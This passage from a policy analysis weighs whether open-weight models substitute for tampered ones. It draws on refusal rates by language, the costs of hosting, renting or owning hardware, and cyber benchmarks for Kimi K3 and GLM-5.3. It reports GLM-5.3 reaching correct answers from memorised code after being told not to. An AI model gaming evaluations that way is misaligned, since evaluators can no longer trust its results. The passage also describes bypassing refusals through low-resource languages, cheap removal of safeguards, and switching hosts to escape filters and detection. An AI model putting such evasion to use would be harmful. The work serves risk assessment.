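| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 12 / 81 | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 10 / 30 | 32% |

Qwen's refusals fell by 71 points, but its substantive answers stayed at 4. Aya gave fewer substantive answers in Somali than in English. Llama appears to have got worse, but Dahir reread all 30 substantive Somali answers and found only nine coherent passages, all from Gemma.

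The model that refused most in Somali was also the only one whose harmful answers were readable. The study was small, one person did the translating, labelling and checking, and the models ran under an English instruction to be harmless. Still, it suggests the risk is greatest when a model knows a language well enough to help in it but has not learned to refuse in it.

Nawal and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different task. A model received one of 296 harmful requests with a web address, decided whether to fetch the page, and then answered. Qwen2.5 3B fetched the page for 72.3% of the English requests, and 76.6% of the answers that followed were harmful, so about 55% of all English requests led to both a fetch and a harmful answer. In Igbo, it fetched far more often (95.6%) but gave harmful answers less often (56.2%), so the combined rate was similar, at about 54%. But for the larger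 Qwen2.5 14B, the same calculation gives 31% for English and 53% for Swahili.

Qwen3.5 27B was very safe on plain requests in Neuwinger and colleagues' test, but when it could look things up, its rate of unsafe responses was about 11% in English and 24% in Chinese, one of its best languages. A low rate on plain requests evidently does not guarantee a low rate when the model has access to outside information.

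Some apparent safety in other languages comes from poor language ability rather than refusal. Nawal and colleagues checked answers graded as not harmful from four small open models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Of these answers, 40.0% were real refusals. In 51.5%, the model gave the language as the reason for not answering or produced something unusable. These models may become harmful in Hindi once they get better at the language.

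### Whether the gap makes a model a substitute

The small models tested here would give little useful help to someone who can use only Somali. Tampering would not change this much, since removing a model's refusals does not improve its Somali.

Latvian and Slovenian are more worrying, because Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to about a third of requests in each language, compared with 0.6% in English. Someone writing in Latvian could get a good deal of harmful text from an unmodified copy of a model that does well on English-language safety tests. A tampered copy would presumably refuse far less, so the unmodified one is only a partial substitute. The 70-billion-weight version complied with only 5.6% of the Latvian requests, so a Latvian speaker who wanted the more capable model would still have reason to tamper with it.

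Tamper resistance would not close such a gap, just as it does not close the gaps between subjects. Wider safety training before release does more. Neuwinger and colleagues' extra training cut Olmo 3 7B's harmful compliance from 21.5% to 2.9% across the 60 languages. But the model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 83.0 to 76.2, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Developers who care mainly about capability may not accept these losses.

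The main missing evidence is whether the answers are useful. Graders in the European and 60-language tests marked answers as harmful or not, without checking whether someone could act on them. Checking that would take native speakers who also know the subject, grading answers to the same requests in English and in the other language. The studies also lack a comparison with a tampered copy in the same language, which is needed to judge whether these models are substitutes for tampering. None of the studies tested GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which are probably better at smaller languages than the 7- to 9-billion-weight models with the largest measured gaps. If GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are fluent in Swahili and refuse less in it than in English, poor answer quality will no longer offset the lower refusal rate.

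## What it costs to run an open model without safeguards

The fourth premise of the argument from substitutes is that compliant open models cost little to run. This is clearly true of small models writing short texts. For the much larger models that help with exploit development, the cost depends on the length of the task and on how much the user will pay for privacy.

### The price as a sum

The price of an unsafeguarded model is the least total cost of getting a compliant model to do a given task. For any one model, the cost is

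$$C = W + S + R + K + D.$$

Here $W$ is the cost of obtaining the weights, $S$ the cost of removing any safeguards that block the task, $R$ the cost of running the model, and $K$ the cost of learning the necessary skill or hiring someone who has it. $D$ is the expected cost of being noticed, $pL$, where $p$ is the probability of being noticed and $L$ is the resulting loss. The price is the lowest $C$ among the models that can do the task.

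Lost capability affects the price through $R$. If each attempt costs $r$ and succeeds with probability $s$, a success costs $r/s$ on average. A weaker model needs more attempts per success, and if $s = 0$, no amount of spending will produce one.

For a minimally safety-trained release, $W$ and $S$ are close to zero. Leung (2026) reported in July, in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, that even the largest open-weight model is free to download. The file is 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so downloading it takes about 35 hours at 100 megabits per second, compared with about 20 minutes for Mistral 7B. $S$ is zero only for requests that a model answers as released. GLM-5.2 answers requests for exploit development but refuses most openly malicious requests, and someone who needed answers to those would have to pay something to get past the refusals.

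$S$ is small even for safety-trained models, for which Casper and colleagues put the computing cost at tens of dollars. An attacker also pays it only once, but pays to run the model on every task. A new safeguard that cost $10,000 to remove would add $100 per task over a hundred tasks. Tamper resistance cannot raise an attacker's cost above that of a ready substitute, because the attacker would then switch, and the substitute's cost depends mostly on $R$, $K$ and $D$.

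### How much memory a model needs

A computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory to run it at a reasonable speed. The memory needed is roughly

$$M = n \times b,$$

where $n$ is the number of weights and $b$ the number of bytes used to store each one. Developers have traditionally published weights at two bytes each. Storing them at one byte or half a byte saves memory and usually makes the model slightly worse.

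| Model | Weights | Two bytes each | One byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.2 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 4 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 750 billion | 1,500 GB | 750 GB | 375 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

The figure of 750 billion weights for GLM-5.2 comes from *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion weights, which Moonshot trained and published at about half a byte each. The Kimi K3 download is about a tenth larger than the table's 1,400 GB, presumably because the format also stores scaling numbers and keeps some weights at higher precision.

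All these figures are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Mistral 7B fits on an ordinary laptop. At the same precision, GLM-5.2 needs about a hundred times as much memory, and Kimi K3 nearly four hundred times as much. A home computer lacks most of the memory these two larger models need.

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights to produce each token. This makes it much faster than its size suggests, but it hardly reduces the memory needed, because the set of weights used changes from token to token and the computer must have all the weights ready.

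### Paying by the token

The easiest way to use a large open-weight model is to pay a company that already runs it. The company charges for each token of input (what the user sends) and output (what the model writes). Many companies can offer the same model because its weights are public. The Manhattan Institute policy paper *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that competition among these companies pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

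Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* (2026) lists the company's July prices as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Input that the service has recently processed costs $0.30 per million, so software that resends the same text pays much less. GLM-5.2 is cheaper. In June, Z.ai and two other hosts charged $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, according to the price tracker LLM Stats. Z.ai's *Pricing*, from May, lists the same prices for the previous model, GLM-5.1, and shows three small models as free.

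*GLM 5.3*, the page for Z.ai's newer model on the hosting service Doubleword, again lists $1.40 and $4.40, with reused input at $0.28. The price per token stayed the same through three generations while the models improved. Older models also get cheaper; Doubleword now charges about a third less for GLM-5.2. It offers an open model with 320 billion weights for $0.15 and $0.50, and describes it as better than GLM-5.2 on coding and tool use. If that seller's claim is even roughly right, a model as good as GLM-5.2 now costs about a ninth of what GLM-5.2 did in June.

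#### Ten thousand short messages

A token is about three-quarters of an English word, according to Puter's *Z.ai GLM API Pricing* (2026). Ten thousand messages of 150 words each come to 1.5 million words, or about 2 million tokens. At the output prices above, generating them costs $1 on the 320-billion-weight model, $8.80 on GLM-5.3 and $30 on Kimi K3.

Reasoning can multiply these costs, because hosts bill it as output. If a model's reasoning is four times as long as the message it writes, the costs rise to $5, $44 and $150. Even then, a message costs at most 1.5 cents, and phishing emails don't require Kimi K3. A small model on a gaming computer could write all ten thousand overnight for a dollar or two of electricity.

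#### A task of 100 million tokens

Agentic tasks use far more tokens, mostly as input. After each step, the software sends the model the history of the task so far and asks what to do next. The price tracker modelcompare.dev assumes that a typical step has 12,000 tokens of input and 600 of output. At GLM-5.3's prices, one step costs

$$\frac{12{,}000 \times \$1.40 + 600 \times \$4.40}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$0.019.$$

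A task of 100 million tokens would take about 7,900 such steps, with 95 million tokens of input and 5 million of output. The table gives the total cost if the host charges full price for all the input, and the total if it charges the lower price for the nine-tenths that repeats text the software has already sent.

| Model | Full price for all input | Lower price for nine-tenths of input |
|---|---|---|
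| Open model with 320 billion weights | $17 | $6 |
| GLM-5.3 | $154 | $58 |
| Kimi K3 | $357 | $126 |

The cost depends as much on the mix of tokens as on the choice of model. A hundred million tokens of Kimi K3 could cost as little as $30 if nearly all were reused input, or as much as $1,500 if all were output. Hosts also sell half-price processing to customers who can wait up to a day for each answer, but that is no use to an agent, because a task with thousands of steps that each depend on the one before could take over twenty years.

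A real example cost more. An October 2026 report, listed on the research organisation Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. At the prices above, $1,000 buys between about 650 million and 1.7 billion tokens, so 100 million is not an excessive guess for a serious agentic task.

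### Renting or buying the hardware

Someone who does not want a host to read their prompts can rent a server and run the model on it. In July 2026, the cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips for $64 an hour, or $2 per chip. That is close to the minimum number of chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*, which would cost $128 an hour at the same rate. GLM-5.2 stored at one byte per weight would need at least ten H100s, for about $20 an hour.

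Renting a server by the hour is expensive for one person because a single agent uses only a fraction of its capacity. At 50 tokens a second, the agent in the 100-million-token task would take about 26 hours to write its 5 million tokens of output. Renting a server for that long costs roughly $1,700 for Kimi K3, compared with $126 to $357 for the same task through a host. A host can charge less because it processes many customers' requests together on the same chips.

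Renting a server would match the host's prices only if the server processed all 100 million tokens in two to six hours, which would require running many agents at once. Yotta Labs (2026), which sells the computing power needed to run Kimi K3, also says that running the model oneself is cheaper only at sustained high volume. This is fairly good evidence because the company would profit from the opposite advice.

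Buying hardware makes sense for smaller models or long-term use. A top gaming graphics card cost under $2,500 in August 2025. Spread over three years, that is a little over $2 a day, plus perhaps $3 a day for electricity if the machine runs constantly. For a trillion-weight model that took up 595 GB, Willison (2026) suggested in January a pair of desktop computers at $10,000 each, with 1,024 GB of memory between them. GLM-5.2 would also fit in that memory at one byte per weight, but Kimi K3 would not.

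If a machine like this writes 20 tokens a second, it takes nearly three days to write the output for one 100-million-token task, not counting the time to read the input. Spread over 100 such tasks, the purchase price comes to $200 per task, about what a host would charge for the larger models, but the work would take at least nine months. Anyone who needed the results sooner would have to buy more machines or give up some privacy.

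### Who can see the work and who can stop it

The three ways of running a model differ in who besides the user can see what it is doing.

| Way of running the model | What the company can see | How someone could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Every request and answer, the account and the payment details | The host can filter requests, limit or close the account, and give records to the police |
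| Rented server | The account, the payment details, and how much computing the customer uses, but not normally the text | The cloud company can refuse the customer or shut the server down |
| Owned hardware | At most, the seller's record of the purchase | Someone has to find the machine |

A hosted service may therefore apply safeguards even if the model has none, so a hosted price is not always the price of an unsafeguarded model. Agarwal's two Kimi K3 set-ups showed that not every host filters requests, so someone blocked by a filter at one company can try another. modelcompare.dev lists GLM-5.3 at 129 providers. Many of them probably resell access to the same few hosts, but one host's filter is still not much of an obstacle to a patient user. Account records are more useful than a single host's filter because they remain after the customer leaves and may help investigators.

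Kimi K3's licence gives Moonshot some influence over its larger competitors. Companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they can sell access to the model, according to Thunder Compute, another cloud company. Moonshot could in principle make filters or account checks a condition of that agreement. Smaller hosts and people who run the model for themselves would be exempt.

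Governments have less influence over open weights than over hosted closed models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A government could order a company in its jurisdiction to stop hosting an open-weight model, but users could move to a host in another country or run their own copy.

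Renting 32 or 64 data-centre chips is more conspicuous than sending text to a host with thousands of customers. A cloud company that checks who its customers are could notice a new one with no obvious business who wants to run a very large model. Someone renting a single chip to run a small model would be much harder to spot, because that is common.

The expected cost of being noticed, $D$, can easily exceed the cost of the tokens. If an attacker expects to lose $100,000 when a host reports them, a 1% chance of being reported has an expected cost of $1,000, several times the hosted cost of the 100-million-token task. Renting a server for Kimi K3 costs about $1,300 to $1,600 more than using a host, so renting is worth the money if it lowers the chance of being noticed by about one and a half percentage points. These sums are only illustrative, and real criminals may be reckless or misjudge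 the odds, but this is why someone might pay five or ten times the going rate for privacy. Host-side controls matter even if they catch few people, because they push cautious attackers towards more expensive ways of running a model.

### How soon strong models reach home computers

An attacker has to pay less for privacy as the models that fit on a home computer become more capable. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a person with one top gaming graphics card could run models that matched the best available anywhere 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch's list showed no newer edition of the estimate in late November 2026, so it is over a year old.

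The method was to compare small open models with leading closed ones on four measures, including a test of graduate-level science and a ranking based on users' preferences. For example, a Qwen model with 31 billion weights scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's general index in July 2025, about eight months after OpenAI's o1 scored 52 in December 2024.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. It may also be longer for models that comply as released. The data include one model from Nous Research's low-refusal line, which was built on a 24-billion-weight Mistral model and released in March 2025. It scored 18 on the same index, possibly with its reasoning switched off. More than a year earlier, Claude 3 Opus had scored 24, and the best open model of similar size in March 2025 scored 48.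 An attacker who wanted the strongest model that would run on a gaming card would have had to choose one from a developer that does more safety training, and perhaps tamper with it.

More recent evidence is weaker but suggests that the trend has continued. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, tracked the best open model that could run on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. Its score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. A score of 20 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of 10, so the article reads too much into the index when it describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months. The improvement is still large, and the laptop's owner got it at no extra cost.

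In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one gaming card with 32 GB of memory in roughly 18 months. Such a card holds at most about 64 billion weights at half a byte each, so the model would have to match GLM-5.2 with less than a tenth of its weights. The forecast is bold but within the range implied by Epoch's earlier estimate.

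#### How many people run models themselves

Most figures on the use of open-weight models don't measure self-hosting. Nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies plan to use more open-weight models over the next year, according to a Capgemini survey reported in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* The article also reports that the financial company Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. A company can do either by paying a provider to host the models instead of running them itself.

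By April 2026, Chinese developers' models accounted for more than 45% of weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, according to the Manhattan Institute. That share leaves out people who run models on their own hardware, because every OpenRouter request goes to a company. Download counts include copies that nobody runs and automated downloads by servers, so neither measure gives even a rough count of people running models at home. The figures do suggest that many legitimate users of open weights prefer the convenience of a host, but attackers have more to hide and may well choose differently.

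### Is the price near zero?

Ten thousand short messages cost a few dollars through a host, or at most about a day's electricity on a home computer, and the user needs little more skill than it takes to install a program. An attacker can also keep this private at no extra charge. $R$, $K$ and $D$ are all small for short texts, so tamper resistance would add almost nothing to the price as long as one compliant model can write well enough.

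Token prices are still modest for long agentic tasks, but the total cost is not near zero. A task that costs hundreds of dollars through a host costs thousands on rented servers, and a $20,000 private machine is slow. The fourth premise therefore still holds for well-funded criminal groups but is weak for lone amateurs attempting something technically difficult in private.

Failed attempts also add to the cost. If a $154 attempt succeeds one time in ten, each success costs about $1,540. GLM-5.2 often made progress on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios but did not complete any of them. More attempts at such tasks, at the same price, may achieve nothing. The investor Tunguz reports that local models matched cloud models on 71.3% of queries in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023, but he still considers the cloud essential for long multi-step reasoning. Small, private models do best mostly on tasks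 that were already cheap.

For the hardest tasks, the largest cost may be skilled supervision. Someone has to help the model when it gets stuck, and that takes knowledge the model was supposed to supply. If an expert's time is worth $100 an hour, ten hours of supervision cost $1,000, more than six times the cost of the tokens in the GLM-5.3 example. Attackers who are already experts can supervise the model themselves, but they also need it less. Better models should need less supervision, which would lower the total cost even if hosts and chipmakers kept their prices the same.

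A tampered model costs as much to run and supervise as a model of the same size and ability released with little safety training. Tampering costs tens of dollars, only a few per cent of the total for a $1,700 task. At present, an attacker would therefore do better to choose the more capable model, even if it needs tampering, since fewer failed attempts could easily save more than tampering costs.

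## How capable the available substitutes are

Running a small compliant model privately costs almost nothing, but that helps an attacker only if the model can do the task. The cost of an unsafeguarded model therefore depends on the task, and for some tasks no suitable model is available at any price.

Suppose for simplicity that a single number measures capability in one domain, such as hacking. A task requires capability $m$. The best open-weight model that complies as released has capability $R$, the best open-weight model overall has $O$, and the best closed model has $F$. At present $R \le O < F$.

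If $m \le R$, the attacker can use a ready substitute. If $m > O$, only a closed model can do the task, and since nobody outside the company has its weights, the attacker can neither tamper with it nor replace it. Tamper resistance can raise the price only in between, where

$$R < m \le O.$$

Most published comparisons measure the distance from $O$ to $F$, which shows roughly how soon open models will be able to do a task. But the case for tamper resistance depends more on the distance from $R$ to $O$.

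### Fraud, propaganda and simple malware

Some harmful tasks need only convincing text, and models from several years ago could already write it. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 8,000 Americans. About 44% of those who read articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020, agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47% of those who read real covert propaganda and 24% of those who saw no article.

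Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found that about 54% of the people they targeted clicked a link in phishing emails that language models had researched and written, the same share as for emails by human experts. Generic phishing emails had a click rate of 12%. The study had only about 100 participants, so the tie with the experts is approximate, but the gap with the generic emails is too large to be chance.

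Both experiments used closed models, but Mistral's unmoderated open model, Mixtral 8x7B, roughly matched GPT-3.5 by the company's own figures. GPT-3.5 is newer than GPT-3, the model used in the propaganda experiment, so a compliant open model has probably been good enough for propaganda since 2023. The evidence is slightly weaker for targeted phishing, because that experiment used leading models of 2024 and part of the task was researching each target.

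Evidence on simple malware is more indirect. Much of this malware is short code that differs from ordinary software mainly in its purpose, so ordinary programming scores are a rough guide. CAISI found that DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, fixed 25% of the bugs in a standard set taken from real software projects. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, fixed 56%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 fixed 63%. A model that can fix more than half of these bugs in large projects should be able to write a short malicious script, though the scores don't show whether the script would get past security software.

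### Technical knowledge and model size

Larger models have more of the knowledge that a technical attack requires. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this in Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion, before and after removing their safeguards. For knowledge they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. For compliance they used a separate set of openly dangerous requests. They then multiplied accuracy $a$ by compliance $c$ to estimate a model's effective dangerous capability:

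$$E = a \times c.$$

On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If a model guesses whenever it lacks the answer, and $k$ is the share of questions it can really answer, then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad k = \frac{4a - 1}{3}.$$

This gives the share of questions each model could really answer, $k$, as 40% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest, which has 400 times as many weights.

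Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but compliance, which had typically been under 5%, rose to as much as 95%. At 95% compliance, $E$ would be about 0.52 for the smallest Llama and 0.81 for the largest, while most models scored under 0.05 as released. By this measure, a fully compliant model small enough to run on a phone is ten times as dangerous as a server-sized model with its safeguards intact.

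A small compliant model can be a reasonable substitute for a tampered one for looking up a single fact, but not for a long task. Suppose a task requires ten correct answers in a row, with no options to choose from, and the answers are independent. A model with a $k$ of 80% succeeds about 11% of the time, and one with a $k$ of 40% about 0.01% of the time. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their measure may overstate the danger, because a model might do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones that stand in for them.

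An attacker who needs the larger model may lose little by tampering with it. Of the study's two methods for removing safety training, one made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with the least damage in the largest models, and the other left quality about the same. So for long technical tasks, a large model with its safety training removed is clearly better than a small compliant one. Tamper resistance would deprive the attacker of that advantage unless a large model also complies as released.

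Large models do not always refuse dangerous requests, either. The unmodified Llama 3.3 70B complied with far more dangerous biology requests than the other models in its family. It was also the most compliant in English of the eight models Neuwinger and colleagues tested.

### Novices in a laboratory

A biological attacker also has to do laboratory work, and a better model may not help much with that. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling those needed to produce a virus. One group could use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other had only the internet.

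About 5% of the group with language models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of the group without. That was four or five people in each group. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, so the models may have helped a fair amount or slightly hindered.

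The most likely explanation is that most novices lacked skills a chat model can't provide, such as manual technique and the ability to recognize a failing culture. If so, a more compliant or more capable model would have changed few outcomes, and neither tampering nor a readily available substitute would have helped these participants much.

The trial is a fair guide to what open models could offer by the end of 2025. In CAISI's evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 83.8 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, between Anthropic's Opus 4 (78.8) and GPT-5 (86.9), both leading closed models from mid-2025. The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. It also did not test people with training, and a biologist stuck on one difficult step might gain a great deal from a model that a novice could not use.

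### Kimi K3 on exploits and network attacks

Hacking has no laboratory stage, so a model can do much more of the work itself, and its capability more often limits what an attacker can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their results on 23 July.

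They first ran all 41 tasks of ExploitBench, the benchmark of Chrome flaws, which gives models credit for each milestone toward a full exploit. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. Its 32% therefore came entirely from partial progress, which mainly helps an expert who can finish the exploit.

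The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network with four subnets and about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it six and seven times.

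One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, but it shows that an open-weight model can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network without help once somebody has given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alerts, and contained a deliberate path to the goal. Real networks may differ in all three respects.

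Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or the network attack. UK AISI and CAISI had to switch off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure what they could do, so the 11.5-step gap is a difference in capability. The public versions have those safeguards on, so a criminal might well get further with Kimi K3 than with a filtered closed model.

The overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber capability is less certain than the estimates for other models because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run and the estimate is based only on ExploitBench.

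### How far open models trail

Capability lag puts this kind of gap in months. If $O(t)$ is the best score of any open-weight model released by date $t$, and $F(u)$ the best score of any closed model by date $u$, the lag is

$$L(t) = t - \min\{u : F(u) \ge O(t)\}.$$

If an open model released in June matches the best closed model of February, the lag is four months. Replacing $O$ with $R$ gives the lag for ready substitutes.

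In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged behind the frontier. It used longer simulated network attacks and 70 short tasks, which ranged from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those that need ten years' experience. It found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. Other estimates range from four to eight months.

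| Open model | Tester | What the test covered | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | General capability | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General capability | 6 months |
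| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | 4 months |
| Best open models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months on average |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different models. GLM-5.2 is better than DeepSeek V4-Pro at hacking, and an estimate of the lag for "open models" should use the better one. The lag also varies by subject. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall but matched the newer Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber.

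Task length has a similar effect. Both models AISI tested lagged further behind on network attacks than on short tasks. They may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going, and AISI says its results cannot show which. It also treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The pattern is starker in an older evaluation, CAISI's November 2025 test of Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 89.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, against GPT-5's 89.8, but only 40.0 against 73.5 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Measuring the lag by knowledge alone would have put it close to zero, even though the model was far behind on hacking tasks.

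Converting scores into months also introduces error. Epoch AI puts the average gap in general capability since January 2026 at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out roughly eight months apart, yet Epoch's average lag is four months, presumably because the leading companies together advanced faster than OpenAI did alone.

Finally, the lag drops when a strong open model comes out, then grows each day until another open model improves on the score. An average over months should therefore differ from a release-day figure even when both are measured correctly.

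### GLM-5.3 and the autumn of 2026

AISI warned that it could not predict from its July figures whether open models would reproduce the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. By one measure, an open model did so about four months after those jumps. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. It held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety. By Z.ai's own figures, reported by Axios, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

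Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that it could build complete exploits without human help. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that it did so in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That difference is well within chance. On 100 tasks from a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

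Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting models like its own Mythos, so it has some interest in finding GLM-5.3 dangerous. But it has an equal interest in its own models looking better than a free one, and these figures do not help with that. The figures are not comparable with Kimi K3's 0 of 41 in the government test. The strongest US models averaged 20 of 41 in that test, while Mythos Preview scored only 14% in Anthropic's, so the two set-ups must have differed a good deal.

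Anthropic's human researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is better evidence of skill than a benchmark of published flaws, because the model could not have memorised the answers. Memorisation is a concern with GLM-5.3 because, in tests by Irregular, it repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after being told not to. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that these violations occurred in evaluations separate from Irregular's attack scenarios.

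In those scenarios, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.2 had completed none. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. GLM-5.3, the most capable open model, did not refuse any of the offensive tasks. For neutral-sounding hacking tasks, $R$ is therefore about equal to $O$ in the notation above, and tampering with GLM-5.3 would gain an attacker little.

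The Straits Times reports that CAISI put GLM-5.3's lag on cyber at around four months, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* matched its score on Epoch AI's cyber index to the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The April jumps may explain the difference. A model that scores between the best models of February and April is about six months behind if a tester matches it to the February model, and about four if the tester matches it to the April model.

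Two November comparisons found smaller gaps. The testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model met 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on WIRED's reporting. In the harder scenario, where models had to get through one company's network to reach another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. Each DeepSeek attempt cost $2 to $3, and each OpenAI attempt cost $17 to $46.

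The security firm A Security reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in specially built web applications and GLM-5.3 found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Five closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, did no better. Each application had 14 flaws, so 93% and 86% differ by one flaw. The test shows that open models are good enough to find ordinary web flaws, a task on which the best closed model could do only slightly better.

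Kimi K3.1 Pro is the main exception to the upward trend because Moonshot deliberately reduced its hacking ability, though only modestly according to the company's own figures.

### Tasks that only closed models can do

AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, is the clearest current example of a task beyond open models. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted attack path, and its machines run automated protection. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 trails GPT-5.6 Sol on exploit development, so it would probably fail too.

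GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, with its safeguards disabled. Attackers cannot get that version, because the public one keeps its safeguards and OpenAI has not published the weights. AISI also switched off some Windows protections and used no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. So even the closed models have not been shown capable of defeating a well-staffed security team.

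The table sets out the schedule by task. Costs are for hosted use and leave out the attacker's skill and the risk of detection.

| Task | Model shown to do it | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and propaganda text | Small open models | A few dollars for 10,000 messages |
| Finding ordinary flaws in web applications | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.81 per flaw, for part of the process |
| Turning a published browser fix into an exploit | GLM-5.3 | About $1,000 |
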